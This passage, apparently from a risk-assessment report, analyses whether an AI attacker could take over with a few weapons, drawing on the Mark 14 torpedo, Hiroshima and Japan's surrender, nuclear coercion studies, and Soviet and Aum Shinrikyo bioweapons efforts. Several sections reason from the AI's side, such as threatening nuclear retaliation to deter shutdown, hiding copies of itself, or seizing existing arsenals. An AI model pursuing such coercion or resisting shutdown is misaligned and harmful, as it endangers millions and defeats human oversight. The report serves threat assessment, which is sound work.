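A small producer has too few weapons to test thoroughly for a shared flaw. If the true failure rate is f, the chance that ten tests in a row succeed is (1 − f)^10, which falls to 5 percent when f is about 26 percent. Ten clean tests therefore rule out, at 95 percent confidence, only failure rates above about 26 percent. Lowering that limit to 10 percent takes 29 clean tests, and lowering it to 1 percent takes 299. A manufacturer making 4 million drones can easily spare 299 for testing, but an attacker with ten weapons would have none left after ten tests. The Manhattan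 Project used one of its three devices in a single test, which covered only one of the two designs it later used.

Flaws that make many units fail are easier to catch. If half of all units fail, five tests will all succeed only about 3 percent of the time. A few tests are therefore usually enough to reveal such a flaw, provided they resemble real use. In the 1920s and 1930s, the US Navy ran many tests that didn't resemble real use.

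### The torpedo that nobody could afford to test

The Mark 14 was the main torpedo of American submarines when the United States entered the Second World War. It cost about $10,000, nearly as much as a fighter aircraft without its engine, according to F. J. Milford's technical history for the Naval Submarine League. The Navy's torpedo station at Newport, Rhode Island, made torpedoes slowly and in small numbers, with skilled machinists fitting many parts by hand. Few officers were willing to destroy one to test it.

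The most advanced component was a magnetic exploder, meant to set off the warhead underneath a ship, where the hull had no armour. In 1926 the Navy fired two live torpedoes with this exploder at an old submarine, according to the Naval Submarine League's *A New Perspective*. One passed under the submarine without exploding, and the other sank it. With one success in two attempts, the 95 percent confidence interval for the true success rate runs from about 1 percent to 99 percent, but the Navy took the result as proof that the exploder worked. It never again used the exploder in a destructive test before the war, according to *Torpedoes*, a chapter of the official history of the Navy's Bureau of Ordnance. Cox (2017), in *H-008-3*, adds that the Navy did not fire a single production torpedo at a real target in peacetime, because torpedoes were expensive, the budget was small and industry couldn't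 make nearly enough of them.

The Mark 14 torpedo had three major faults. It ran about ten feet deeper than set. Its magnetic exploder often went off too early or not at all. Its contact exploder, meant to fire when the torpedo struck a ship, tended to jam on a square hit, which was the kind crews aimed for. These faults did not stop every torpedo, but they came from the design, so loading more torpedoes was a poor remedy. The faults also made each other harder to diagnose, since nobody could learn much about the exploders while torpedoes were passing far beneath their targets.

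Newport had measured the running depth many times, but with an instrument that had the same flaw as the torpedo's depth control. Both sensed water pressure at places where the water rushing past made it too low by almost the same amount, so the instrument recorded about the depth that had been set while the torpedo ran deeper. Practice torpedoes also carried lighter heads than real ones, so that they would float to the surface for recovery. Crews set them to pass under the target ship to avoid damaging either, and no one checked how far under they went.

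One warning came in 1938, when half the torpedoes that a group of destroyers fired off California malfunctioned. Many came up with mud on their noses from water 90 feet deep. The officer the Bureau sent to investigate gave more weight to signs of poor maintenance than to the mud.

The missing tests took place during the war. In the first weeks of fighting around the Philippines, submarines made 45 attacks with at least 96 Mark 14s and sank three ships (Matthews, 2011, *Mark XIV Torpedo Case Study*). By June 1942, crews had fired more than 800 torpedoes, about a year's production. Rear Admiral Charles Lockwood then had a submarine fire a few through fishing nets off Australia, and the holes showed how deep the torpedoes ran. The fault in the contact exploder took another year to emerge. In July 1943, the submarine *Tinosa* crippled a giant Japanese tanker and then hit it again and again with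 torpedoes that didn't explode. The Navy needed 21 months of war to find and fix all three faults.

Even with so many shots, the evidence was hard to interpret. Submariners believed that about 10 percent of their torpedoes exploded early, while the Bureau put the figure at no more than 2 percent. One report from mid-1943 listed only nine contact-exploder failures in more than 1,800 shots. A small attacker would have far less data and would probably not get a second attempt in which to use it.

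### Bad management or bad luck

Most historians blame the Bureau of Ordnance for much of the torpedo failure. The Bureau was so secretive that many officers knew nothing about the magnetic exploder until just before the war, and it insisted for months that the crews were at fault. Matthews argues that cheap substitutes for live tests existed all along, such as dropping a dummy warhead from a crane to imitate a direct hit, as Lockwood's staff eventually did. On this view, scarcity explains why the Navy fired so few live torpedoes in tests but doesn't excuse its failure to test the parts.

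But other navies made similar mistakes. Milford notes that German torpedoes had almost the same faults, for which the German navy court-martialled four senior officers, and that the British also gave up on their magnetic exploder. Japan's navy, however, tested torpedoes extensively with live shots at target ships and went to war with reliable ones, although developing its best model took from the early 1920s until 1935 and caused several accidental explosions.

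*A New Perspective* is less critical of the Bureau. It treats the much better magnetic exploders the Bureau had by 1944 and 1945 as a partial vindication, since the basic idea was sound. If anything, this makes the case more discouraging for a small attacker, because specialists with a sound idea still needed two decades and a war to make it work reliably.

The Navy had more trouble when it tried to make torpedoes somewhere new. A plant at Forest Park, Illinois, began producing the closely related Mark 15 in 1943, and its first torpedoes had many defects. Much of what Newport's craftsmen knew existed only in their memories or in a foreman's notebook. Some of this was probably *tacit knowledge*, know-how gained by practice that written instructions do not convey, and some was ordinary information that nobody had written down. An AI could help collect the ordinary information by asking good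 questions and keeping better records. It would find the tacit knowledge harder to acquire, especially if the skilled workers were unwilling to help.

Forest Park also shows that manufacturing can introduce a shared flaw even when the design is sound. Cadmium was scarce, so the plant coated the inside of some parts with zinc instead. The zinc corroded and clogged the water strainers, which made engines fail. The Navy had to recall the torpedoes and have the parts stripped and recoated. A small attacker depends entirely on its first few units, which are the most likely to have this sort of problem.

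The United States could keep fighting for 21 months with faulty torpedoes because it had other weapons and plenty of factories. If an AI attacked with ten untested weapons and they all failed, people would know what it was trying to do and could start shutting it down.

### Whether simulation could replace tests

A very capable AI might be able to avoid all this by simulating its weapons in enough detail. The Mark 14 gives this idea some support. Milford notes that the theory needed to predict the depth error was readily available in the 1930s, though most of the designers were probably unfamiliar with it. The contact exploder had worked well in a torpedo that travelled at 33.5 knots, but the Mark 14 travelled at 46.3, which made the forces in a direct hit almost twice as large ((46.3 / 33.5)² ≈ 1.9). The magnetic exploder depended on the Earth's magnetic field, and physicists already knew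 that the field slopes differently in the South Pacific than in Rhode Island. An AI that checked the design against textbook physics could plausibly have caught all three faults before anyone built a torpedo.

Nuclear weapons offer some support too. The United States stopped explosive testing in 1992 and for decades afterwards relied heavily on computer simulations to judge whether its stockpile still worked. But scientists could check those simulations against data from more than 1,000 earlier tests. This is good evidence that simulation can extend a long record of testing, but much weaker evidence that it can replace testing for a new kind of weapon.

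A simulation leaves out whatever its maker didn't think of. Newport already had a check on its depth control, but the check was useless because it rested on the same mistake. A simulation that shares a wrong assumption with the design will miss the error in the same way. Even a perfect model of the torpedo as designed wouldn't have included Forest Park's zinc, or the effects of age, storage and rough handling that the official history lists among the things Newport's tests couldn't reproduce. The Samsung engineer makes a similar argument about chip plants, where engineers still have to run real wafers to find out why chips fail.

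Simulation should work best for weapons whose physics is well understood and whose parts are easy to measure, and worst for those whose results depend on living things or on how an opponent reacts. An AI could also combine simulation with cheap tests of individual parts, like Lockwood's crane test, and save the few complete weapons for the attack.

Suppose this cut the risk of a shared flaw from 30 percent to 5 percent. The highest possible chance of success would then rise from 70 percent to 95 percent, a much bigger gain than any number of extra copies could give. An AI that expected people to shut it down soon anyway might accept those odds. One that had time to wait might not, especially since it would have few full-scale results to check the 5 percent against. It might want at least one live test, but a test of a very powerful weapon is hard to hide and could warn everyone of the attack.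 If the AI could get control of weapons that people have already built and tested, it would avoid both the risk and the need for industry.

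## Nuclear weapons and coercion with a small arsenal

Nuclear weapons are the obvious choice for an attacker who can have only a few weapons, since a single one can destroy most of a city. But destroying a city doesn't necessarily make an opponent give in. Historians still disagree about whether the two bombs the United States dropped on Japan in 1945 led it to surrender.

### One bomb in place of a fleet

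On the night of 9 March 1945, the United States sent more than 330 B-29 bombers to burn Tokyo (Wellerstein, *Tokyo Hiroshima*, 2014). Of these, 279 dropped their bombs, according to *Bombing of Tokyo (10 March 1945)*. On 6 August, one B-29 dropped one atomic bomb on Hiroshima. Most of the figures below come from the United States Strategic Bombing Survey, a government study whose investigators worked in Japan after the surrender.

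| | Tokyo, 9–10 March | Hiroshima, 6 August |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft that dropped bombs | 279 | 1 |
| Bombs | 1,667 tons, mostly incendiary | One, with an explosive yield of about 16,000 tons of TNT |
| Area destroyed | About 15 square miles | Just over 4 square miles |
| Deaths | 90,000 to over 100,000 | 60,000 to 70,000 in the Survey's count, more in later ones |

The Tokyo raid destroyed more than three times the area, partly because a firebomb only has to start a fire, and the city itself is the fuel. A single huge explosion also wastes much of its energy on buildings at the centre that a far smaller blast would have flattened.

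The atomic bomb allowed far fewer aircraft to do the same damage. The Survey estimated that matching the damage to Hiroshima with ordinary weapons would have taken 220 B-29s carrying 2,100 tons of bombs, and that Nagasaki would have taken 125 B-29s carrying 1,200 tons. By these estimates, the two atomic bombs did as much damage as about 3,300 tons of ordinary bombs, roughly what American bombers dropped every two and a half days in July 1945.

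For a country that already had the bombers, this was a modest gain, because bombers can fly again. The Americans lost 14 aircraft in the Tokyo raid, or 5 percent of those that bombed. Over the ten days of city raids that began that night, they lost 22 aircraft in 1,595 flights, or 1.4 percent. At those rates, a force of 220 bombers would have lost 3 to 11 aircraft over Hiroshima. But the attacker would have needed all 220, along with their crews and airfields. The atomic bomb mattered most to an attacker that could never assemble such a fleet, if it could get the bomb.

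The Survey made its verdict on the new weapon conditional on the attacker having control of the air and "an adequate supply of atomic bombs". Without both, the attacker might run into the same problems as in conventional bombing. Long-range missiles have since made control of the air less important. The size of the American supply was already an issue in Tokyo within days of Hiroshima.

### What made Japan surrender

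By the summer of 1945, Japan had lost most of its navy and merchant fleet, and American bombers were burning its cities. Its leaders still hoped to avoid the unconditional surrender that the Allies demanded in the Potsdam Proclamation of 26 July. Some wanted the Soviet Union, which was still neutral, to mediate a settlement. Others wanted to make an American invasion so bloody that the United States would offer better terms.

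The United States bombed Hiroshima on 6 August. Early on 9 August the Soviet Union invaded Japanese-held Manchuria, and a few hours later the Americans bombed Nagasaki. That night Emperor Hirohito broke a deadlock among Japan's leaders and chose to surrender on one condition, concerning his own position. Because all this happened within four days, the order of events does little to show what caused the surrender, and historians have to argue from diaries, telegrams and later testimony.

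Wilson (2007), in *The Winning Weapon?*, makes the boldest case that the bomb didn't make Japan surrender. In the three weeks before Hiroshima, American bombers attacked 25 Japanese cities, and eight of them suffered greater damage than Hiroshima did. If losing those cities didn't make Japan surrender, Wilson sees no reason why losing one more should have. But Soviet entry into the war ruined both of Japan's plans, because the Soviets could no longer mediate and Japan couldn't fight its last great battle against two invaders.

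Wilson also points out that the Supreme Council, the six men who ran the government, did not meet until three days after Hiroshima but met within six hours of hearing about the Soviet invasion. But on 8 August, before anyone in Tokyo knew of the invasion, an admiral wrote in his diary about a council meeting already planned for the next day. This entry, which Wilson quotes, weakens the argument.

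Hasegawa (2007), in *The Atomic Bombs and the Soviet Invasion*, argues more moderately that neither the bombs nor Soviet entry into the war was a decisive blow, but that Soviet entry mattered more. The best evidence is a telegram that Foreign Minister Togo sent on 7 August, the day after Hiroshima, urging Japan's ambassador in Moscow to get an answer about mediation. The government was evidently still following its old plan. Hasegawa adds that Japan's leaders would have sacrificed millions more lives to keep the imperial system, and that civilian deaths worried them mainly because the deaths might set off a revolt. He thinks Soviet entry alone might have brought surrender before November, but the bombs alone would not have.

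The political scientist Robert Pape had reached a similar view in 1993 from a general theory of coercion. He holds that governments give in when they see that their military strategy will fail, and much less often because their civilians are suffering. On this theory, the blockade and the Soviet invasion mattered because they made Japan's plan for a last battle hopeless. Sullivan, in *Mechanism for Strategic Coercion*, notes that Pape's theory treats a state as a single rational actor, which fits poorly with a council that had split roughly in half.

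The historian Sadao Asada defends the bomb's importance in *Tsuyoshi Hasegawa vs. Sadao Asada*, an exchange of letters. He replies that Soviet entry into the war didn't persuade the generals to surrender either, since the war minister and the army's chief of staff still wanted to fight afterward. In his account, they gave way only when the emperor intervened, and the shock of the bomb moved him to do so.

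Richard Frank, another historian, agrees about the emperor but argues in the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Ending the Pacific War* (2009) that ending the war took two steps. Someone with authority had to decide on surrender, and then the armed forces had to obey. Frank finds no record of the emperor mentioning the Soviets when making the decision early on 10 August. The emperor spoke of unrest at home, poor preparations against an invasion, and the destructiveness of atomic and conventional air attacks. (Wilson, however, quotes the emperor telling an adviser the day before that Soviet entry made it more urgent to end the war.)

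The second step was uncertain. Two of the three main army commands overseas, with a quarter to a third of all Japanese military personnel, at first announced they would not surrender. The emperor's public broadcast on 15 August mentioned the bomb but not the Soviets, while the message to the armed forces two days later mentioned the Soviets but not the bomb. Wilson takes the second message as a sign that soldiers would not have accepted civilian suffering as a reason to stop. Frank argues that the overseas commanders could understand a Soviet army coming towards them, while atomic bombs posed no such threat to their troops.

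The surviving evidence may never settle this. The government destroyed many of its records before the occupation began, and the leaders who survived had reasons to mislead. On 12 or 13 August, the navy minister privately called the bombs and the Soviet entry into the war "gifts from the gods", because they let the leaders surrender without admitting how afraid they were of their own people. The bomb was an especially convenient excuse for the military, since nobody could blame a general for losing to an unexpected scientific discovery.

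But the dispute matters less for judging what a small attacker could do than for the history of the war. Nobody in the debate describes two bombs defeating an otherwise secure opponent. Even on the reading most favourable to the bomb, it forced the surrender of a country that was already under blockade, short of food and facing two huge armies. The Survey said that Japan would have surrendered by the end of 1945 without the bomb, Soviet entry or even a planned invasion. That is probably too confident, because Frank finds no record of any Japanese leader proposing surrender terms before Hiroshima.

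Japan's militarists first denied that the Hiroshima bomb was atomic. They then argued that even if it was, the United States couldn't have many, because Japan's own scientists had learned how hard it was to produce the fissile material. The bombing of Nagasaki weakened that argument, and the United States was in fact producing more bombs, with ten scheduled by the end of November. An attacker with only two bombs would have had to bluff after using the second.

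### How many weapons deterrence needs

Deterring an opponent is easier than coercing one, because the opponent only has to leave things as they are. In the 1960s the American defence secretary, Robert McNamara, tried to quantify what deterrence required. His standard was *assured destruction*, the ability to absorb a Soviet first strike and still destroy 20 to 25 percent of the Soviet population and half of Soviet industry. The U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note* summarises his analysts' calculations for one-megaton warheads, each equivalent to a million tons of TNT and about 60 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb.

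| Warheads delivered | Soviet population killed | Soviet industry destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 15% (about 37 million people) | 59% |
| 200 | 21% | 72% |

The second hundred warheads add only 6 percentage points to the deaths and 13 to the industrial damage. The target list starts with the biggest and most industrial cities, so each further warhead destroys a smaller place. The analysts found that beyond 200 warheads, the extra destruction was small compared with the expense.

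The threshold was a judgement, since nobody could show that Soviet leaders would accept losing 15 percent of their people but not 21 percent. Arms Control Wonk (2011) gives an earlier version, which required killing 25 to 30 percent of the population and destroying two-thirds of industry.

The table also counts only warheads that reach their targets. The arsenal a country has to own is

warheads owned = warheads delivered / (share that survives a first strike × share of those that arrive)

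A country that wants to deliver 100 warheads must launch 125 if 80 percent of those it launches arrive. To have 125 left after an enemy's first strike, it needs about 139 if 90 percent survive and 1,250 if only 10 percent do. Hiding the weapons well can therefore reduce the number needed far more than better manufacturing could.

The argument for Polaris, the American submarine-launched missile, was that a small nuclear force is enough to deter an attack if it can survive one. The Soviets couldn't find and destroy all the submarines at once. This idea became known as *minimum deterrence*. *Promise and Power*, Shapley's biography of McNamara, describes a Navy-based study which concluded that 200 Polaris missiles would be enough to deter a Soviet attack for good. McNamara still ended up with 656 Polaris missiles and 1,000 land-based Minuteman missiles. McGeorge Bundy, President Kennedy's national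 security adviser, wrote in a passage quoted by Arms Control Wonk that McNamara chose 1,000 because Congress would find it acceptably large. The Air Force had wanted between 2,400 and 10,000.

Several countries now have much smaller arsenals. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), an annual survey for the Stockholm research institute SIPRI, estimates that in January 2026 France had about 290 warheads, India 190, Pakistan 170 and Israel 90. North Korea had probably assembled around 60 and had enough material for at least 90. Its estimated total had risen by 10 in a year and by 30 since 2023, according to Asia Business Daily's *President Lee* (2026).

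Sixty warheads are less than 1 percent of the roughly 9,745 in the world's military stockpiles, but they may be enough to deter an attack. If a surprise strike destroyed 90 percent of them, and each of the six survivors had an even chance of reaching a city, the chance of at least one arriving would be 1 − 0.5^6, or about 98 percent. A shared flaw in the missiles would lower that figure, but an attacker could hardly rely on such a flaw existing. The chance of at least one warhead arriving is often the right test for deterrence, because few governments would accept the loss of a city in return for a successful attack.

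North Korea's experience is only modest evidence that this works. Nobody has invaded it since its first nuclear test in 2006, but the same was true of the half-century before that, when it relied on a large army and an alliance with China. North Korea also keeps expanding its arsenal, which suggests that its leaders don't regard a few dozen warheads as enough. Kristensen and Korda think the leaders want to threaten nearby and distant targets and to have more options for using the weapons.

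### Two studies of nuclear threats

Compellence is harder to study because many threats are secret or ambiguous. In the best-known attempt, *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail* (2013), Sechser and Fuhrmann collected more than 200 cases between 1918 and 2001 in which one state demanded something from another and backed the demand with a military threat. They compared how often states with and without nuclear weapons got their way. The comparison included threats that were not explicitly nuclear.

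The Arms Control Association's *The Limited Power of Nuclear Threats*, a review of the book that followed, reports the results of 210 threats. Nuclear-armed states succeeded 10 times, or in 20 percent of the threats they made, while states without nuclear weapons succeeded 32 percent of the time. Having nuclear weapons when the target had none didn't help. States in that position succeeded 16 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for states without nuclear weapons.

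There are too few cases to show that nuclear weapons make threats less effective. Ten successes at a rate of 20 percent means only about 50 threats by nuclear states, and a 12-point gap between groups of 50 and 160 could well be chance. Sechser and Fuhrmann conclude only that nuclear states are no more likely to succeed than others, even after allowing for some of the ways their cases might be unusual.

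Their explanation resembles Schelling's distinction between brute force and coercion. A threat is persuasive if the threatener could take what it wants, or could punish the target without much harm to itself. Nuclear weapons are bad at capturing territory in usable condition, and using them over a minor dispute would bring a worldwide backlash and possibly retaliation. They can still deter, because a state may well use them when its survival is at stake.

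Matthew Kroenig, another political scientist, reached a much more favourable conclusion about nuclear weapons in the same journal issue. Kroenig asked whether the side with more nuclear weapons tended to win crises in which both sides had them. According to South Asian Voices, the data covered 20 crises between 1945 and 2001, which gave 52 observations because Kroenig counted each pair of opponents twice, once from each side. The theory is that a crisis is a contest in taking risks. Both sides would suffer terribly in a nuclear war, but the side with the bigger arsenal expects to suffer somewhat less, so it can hold out longer.

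Kroenig found that states with nuclear superiority were more likely to win nuclear crises. *The Correlates of Nuclear Crisis Outcomes*, a chapter of a later book, reports that superior states were more than ten times as likely as inferior ones to achieve their basic goals.

Sechser and Fuhrmann and Kroenig could both be right, because much of their disagreement comes from asking different questions. Sechser and Fuhrmann ask whether having nuclear weapons helps a state compel others, most of which have none, while Kroenig asks whether having more of them helps against another nuclear state. They also define success differently. Kroenig counts a state as winning if it achieves its basic goals, which may include defending what it already has, but Sechser and Fuhrmann count a success only when the target met a demand. In a post on the political science blog Duck of Minerva, Kroenig likewise points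 out that the two studies use different variables to explain different outcomes.

Some of the disagreement is about how to classify cases. In the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, the United States demanded that the Soviet Union remove its missiles from Cuba, which sounds like compellence. But the Soviet Union had changed the situation by putting them there, so it could equally be called the challenger and the United States the defender. A reviewer in H-Diplo/ISSF's *Roundtable XI-15* uses this case to ask how much Sechser and Fuhrmann's results depend on such choices. With only ten nuclear successes in the data, reclassifying two or three cases would change the success rate noticeably.

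Selection is a deeper problem for both studies, because states choose their threats and stronger states may demand more. Another post on Duck of Minerva gives a hypothetical example in which strong states demand 90 percent of whatever is in dispute, weak states demand 30 percent, and both succeed half the time. The strong states gain 45 percent on average and the weak ones 15 percent, so equal success rates can hide a large advantage. Weak targets may also give in before anyone makes a threat, and those cases never enter the data.

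In at least one reanalysis, *Survivability Not Superiority*, Higgins found that Kroenig's result disappears under other reasonable ways of coding the cases and building the statistical model. Having a second-strike force that could survive an attack seemed to matter instead. This finding is more favorable to small arsenals, since a state can protect 60 warheads without matching an opponent's thousands. Ruiz and Preble (2026), in *Why Strategic Superiority Still Doesn't Matter*, add that President Kennedy concluded at the worst moment of the Cuban crisis that superiority was of no use, although the United States was far ahead.

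*Compelling with the Bomb*, a 2024 draft by Downes and Glaser, offers a partial explanation for the conflicting findings on whether a nuclear advantage helps states win crises. In some crises, both sides knew about each other's weapons and could have backed away. Those that stayed were probably well matched, so the nuclear balance won't predict the winner. In other crises, the threat surprised the target. The nuclear balance hadn't yet influenced who entered the crisis, so a large advantage should raise the chance of success. Downes and Glaser find that nuclear compellence worked about 30 percent of the time, and they develop the argument further in *Revisiting the Effectiveness of Nuclear Compellent Threats*. *How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019) similarly attributes the conflicting findings to grouping together crises that work in different ways.

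On this evidence, coercion with nuclear weapons sometimes works but fails more often. In every case a state made the threat, and very few of the demands were as large as giving up control of a country.

### Whether people would give in to an AI

An AI with a few warheads would face the same problem as Schelling's coercer, whose victims must expect harm if they refuse and safety if they comply. Let H be the harm that the AI threatens, p the chance that it inflicts that harm if people resist, and q the chance that it does so even if they comply. Let L be what they lose by complying. Giving in makes sense only if

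(p − q) × H > L

A more powerful weapon raises H, the threatened harm, but doesn't change the other terms. If people see a 60 percent chance of attack if they resist and a 50 percent chance if they comply, complying reduces the harm they expect from an attack by only a tenth of H.

The first difficulty is getting people to believe the threat, which determines p. Japan's militarists doubted that the United States, then the richest country, could have many bombs, and people would have much better grounds to doubt an AI with no known nuclear industry. The AI could prove that it had a weapon by setting one off, but if it had three, it would have only two left. People would also question whether it would carry out the threat. An AI that still needed human power stations and chip plants would damage its own means of survival by destroying cities. One that didn't need them could make the threat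 more credibly, but it would have less reason to keep its promise to spare people, which raises q.

Whoever makes the threat also has to survive retaliation. An AI might have an advantage over a state here, because it has no cities or population to lose. If copies of it could run in many unknown places, it would be hard to find and destroy, like a Polaris submarine. If it needed a few large data centres, it would be more like a missile in a known silo, and people could disable it without nuclear weapons by cutting off the electricity. An AI in that position might have to use its warheads early or lose the chance.

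Compliance must also be worth more to people than resistance. Since p − q can't exceed 1, a threat fails whenever L is at least as large as H. Many people would think L enormous if the demand were to hand over humanity's future permanently. A few warheads could kill millions of people but would leave most of the world intact, and RAND researchers doubt that even a full nuclear war would kill everyone. So for most governments, H would be much smaller than L.

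The AI could ask for less. A series of small demands, each with a small L, might add up to a great deal, although people who foresaw the later demands would count them as part of the first. The AI could also use its weapons only to deter, by threatening to retaliate if anyone tried to shut it down. That looks like the most plausible use of a small arsenal. People might decide that leaving the AI alone was safer than attacking it, especially if they didn't expect it to take over later, and this would give the AI more time.

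Downes and Glaser's argument suggests that surprise would help the AI, because people couldn't have prepared for a threat they didn't foresee. But an AI would also have to coerce many governments, each with its own willingness to take risks. If it needed all nine nuclear-armed states to comply, and each had an independent 80 percent chance of complying, the chance that all nine would comply is only about 13 percent. Real governments would influence one another, so a few early surrenders might bring others, or governments might unite against the AI. In 1945 the United States needed one emperor to consent and one country's armed forces to obey, and the armed forces only just did.

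### Building weapons and seizing existing ones

How much industry an attacker needs depends mainly on whether it has to build its weapons. If it does, it needs plants like those that took most of the Manhattan Project's money, even for a few warheads, and an AI would have to prevent people from noticing the plants or stopping them.

An AI that gained control of existing weapons would not need plants to produce them or face the risks of an untested design, and people would readily believe that the weapons existed. Kristensen and Korda estimate that about 4,012 warheads were on missiles or with aircraft in January 2026, including 2,100 to 2,200 on high alert.

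It is uncertain whether an AI could ever gain such control. Kristensen and Korda report that many nuclear command and communication systems now use AI, but that experts assume it mainly supports maintenance, training and routine monitoring, and does not handle targeting or have launch authority. Secrecy makes this assumption hard to check. Even if an AI gained control of one country's weapons, humans would still control those of the other eight nuclear-armed countries.

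A seized arsenal would eventually become useless without people to maintain it. The United States plans to keep its Minuteman III missiles until at least 2050, but they need constant maintenance, and their replacement, the Sentinel, is at least four years late and about 81 percent over its original cost. Russia's new Sarmat missile is more than eight years late and has failed more test launches than it has passed. If two countries with some 80 years of experience find it this hard to renew their arsenals, an AI without its own industry would probably need the existing crews and technicians to cooperate before it could use the weapons to coerce anyone else for long.

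## Pathogens, which multiply after release

A contagious *pathogen*, meaning an organism or virus that causes disease, offers an attacker another way to avoid building a weapons industry. Unlike a nuclear weapon, whose energy is all built in at the factory, a pathogen can be released in a small quantity and then multiply in its victims' bodies.

### Multiplication outside the factory

After 30 doublings, one infection becomes just over a billion. Ukraine reportedly made about 4 million drones in 2025, and at that rate it would need 250 years to make a billion.

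Real outbreaks slow down because they run out of people to infect. Epidemiologists describe how contagious a disease is by its *basic reproduction number*, R₀, the average number of people whom one case infects when nobody is immune. A textbook relation connects it to the share of people who eventually catch the disease, z. If everyone mixes freely, an average person will be exposed to infection R₀ × z times over the whole outbreak. If those exposures fall at random, the chance of having none is e^(−R₀z). The people who have none are the ones who escape, so

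1 − z = e^(−R₀z)

The equation has no simple solution, but a computer can find z by trial and error. An outbreak stops growing once each case infects fewer than one other person on average, which happens if people cut their infectious contacts by more than the fraction 1 − 1/R₀.

| Reproduction number | Share infected if nobody reacts | Cut in contacts that halts growth |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 31% | 17% |
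| 1.5 | 58% | 33% |
| 2 | 80% | 50% |
| 3 | 94% | 67% |

The number of people infected at the start doesn't appear in the equation, provided it is a tiny part of the population. Starting with 1,000 infections instead of one saves about ten doublings, so the outbreak grows sooner but not much bigger. (A very small outbreak can also die out by chance.) For almost every other weapon in this report, a thousand times the output has roughly a thousand times the effect. Contagion is an exception, as is self-spreading computer code, so an attacker who relied on it would have little use for high yield or low unit cost.

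None of this applies to diseases that don't pass from person to person. Their effect depends on how much the attacker makes, as with shells or drones, so harming ten times as many people takes roughly ten times the quantity. The term "biological weapon" covers both kinds, and the biggest biological weapons programme in history put a lot of effort into producing large quantities.

### What the Soviet Union got from its programme

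The Soviet Union began working on biological weapons in 1928. At the end of 1971, just before signing the treaty that bans such weapons, its leaders approved a huge expansion of the programme, and they kept it going in secret for two decades. *Factors in illicit bioweapons programs* (Smithson 2025) puts its size at 40 to 50 sites and about 65,000 scientists, engineers and technicians. That is about half the Manhattan Project's peak workforce, but the Soviet programme lasted far longer. The head of its civilian branch nevertheless thought it cost a small fraction of what other weapons did. In 1987 Mikhail Gorbachev approved a billion-dollar five-year plan for it.

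Seven or eight of the sites were production plants, mostly kept on standby for a major war. According to *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014), they could together have begun making thousands of tons of material within a year of an order. Such a large capacity suggests that planners did not expect to rely on contagion alone.

It is unclear what the Soviet Union gained from this effort. Leitenberg found that by 1990 the stockpile still consisted of older strains, although the purpose of the expansion had been to use genetic engineering. The delivery systems could not reach any part of the United States except Alaska, so he infers that the targets were in Europe and China. He asks why Soviet leaders wanted the weapons and in what circumstances they would have used them, but doesn't settle either question.

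Carus (2014), reviewing a long history of the programme by Leitenberg and two colleagues, finds it hard to believe that such a massive effort produced so little military capability. His review suggests this may be because microorganisms are "less tractable than atoms". They can unexpectedly gain or lose some property, while a weapon designer needs predictability above all. In his view, using biology to cause mass death is in many ways a much harder scientific problem than building a nuclear weapon.

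But the results may look poor partly because outsiders can't see the full records. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, notes that the official documents are still secret. Most of what outsiders know comes from former employees of the civilian branch, who didn't have the clearances to learn about high-level decisions. The military may have had better weapons or clearer plans than they knew about.

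The programme's value for coercion is easier to judge. In 1938 the Soviet defence minister made an ordinary deterrent threat, publicly declaring that the Red Army was ready to use biological weapons if an enemy used them first. After the treaty, Soviet leaders denied having such weapons. A government can't openly threaten anyone with weapons it claims not to have, so the later and much larger programme could do little to deter or compel. When the United States and Britain learned more about it from a senior defector in 1989, they pressed Gorbachev to shut it down.

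### Knowledge that written instructions leave out

The Soviet programme also shows how hard it can be to transfer biological know-how, even between sites with the same owner. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies weapons programmes at George Mason University, describes two such transfers in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*. A Russian institute designed two weapons and sent samples and extensive written protocols to other plants, but staff there couldn't produce either weapon until the designers came to work beside them.

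One of the transfers, to a plant in Kazakhstan, took five years. The visiting scientists filled the gaps in the staff's knowledge, but adapting the process to the plant's equipment, people and local conditions took another three years of experiments. The resulting weapon differed somewhat from the institute's design.

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley attributes this to tacit knowledge, and thinks most people define the term too narrowly, as a set of laboratory tips that someone could write down. Some of it belongs to individuals, who may not know they are doing anything special, and some exists only in a team, so no member has all of it and it disappears when the team breaks up. Instructions from an AI would not supply either kind, and a beginner couldn't tell which instructions were wrong. Turning a pathogen into a weapon also takes several later stages, each needing different skills, and a failure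 at any of them can ruin the whole effort.

Olvera gives a more basic example in *Tacit Knowledge*. Almost all lab work in biology involves moving small amounts of liquid with a pipette, a device like a very precise eye dropper. Students sometimes need more than 50 attempts before it works, and they usually learn by watching someone who can already do it.

Secrecy makes learning harder. In the Soviet programme, supervisors told new scientists not to talk to people in neighbouring laboratories, and Smithson writes that hardly anyone knew the full scope of the work even at their own institute. Ouagrham-Gormley (2012), in *Barriers to Bioweapons*, argues that covert programmes suffer most from this kind of obstacle, because hiding the work restricts the spread of knowledge within the programme. An AI might be less affected, because its copies could share everything with one another without revealing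 anything to outsiders, but any human helpers would still have to learn in secret.

### Aum Shinrikyo's failure

Aum Shinrikyo was a Japanese cult that hoped to kill very large numbers of people. It had tens of thousands of members, some trained scientists and engineers, and assets worth more than a billion dollars by some estimates. In the 1990s it ran a biological weapons programme that *Aum Shinrikyo's biological weapons efforts* (Bleek) describes as the most extensive yet discovered outside a government.

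The cult's biological attacks are not known to have killed anybody, and its 1995 attack on the Tokyo subway used a chemical weapon. *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program* (Rosenau, 2001) treats the failure as a puzzle because the group had so much money and such dedicated people. *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012), written with help from key insiders, also reports difficulties in making the agents. Ouagrham-Gormley found that the cult ran into the same intangible obstacles as the much larger state programmes.

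The cult was an eccentric organisation, and most of its scientists were young and inexperienced. A more competent group might have done better, though we can't tell from one case how much better. Bleek adds that repeated failures did not deter the cult, which is worrying because an attacker that survives its failures can try again. An AI would probably not be able to try again if its intentions became known after the first attempt.

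### Whether AI makes up for missing skill

By early 2025, AI systems were very good at answering questions about laboratory work. One OpenAI model beat 94 percent of expert virologists at troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to a post for METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems. Several experiments have since tested whether AI helps people with little or no laboratory experience.

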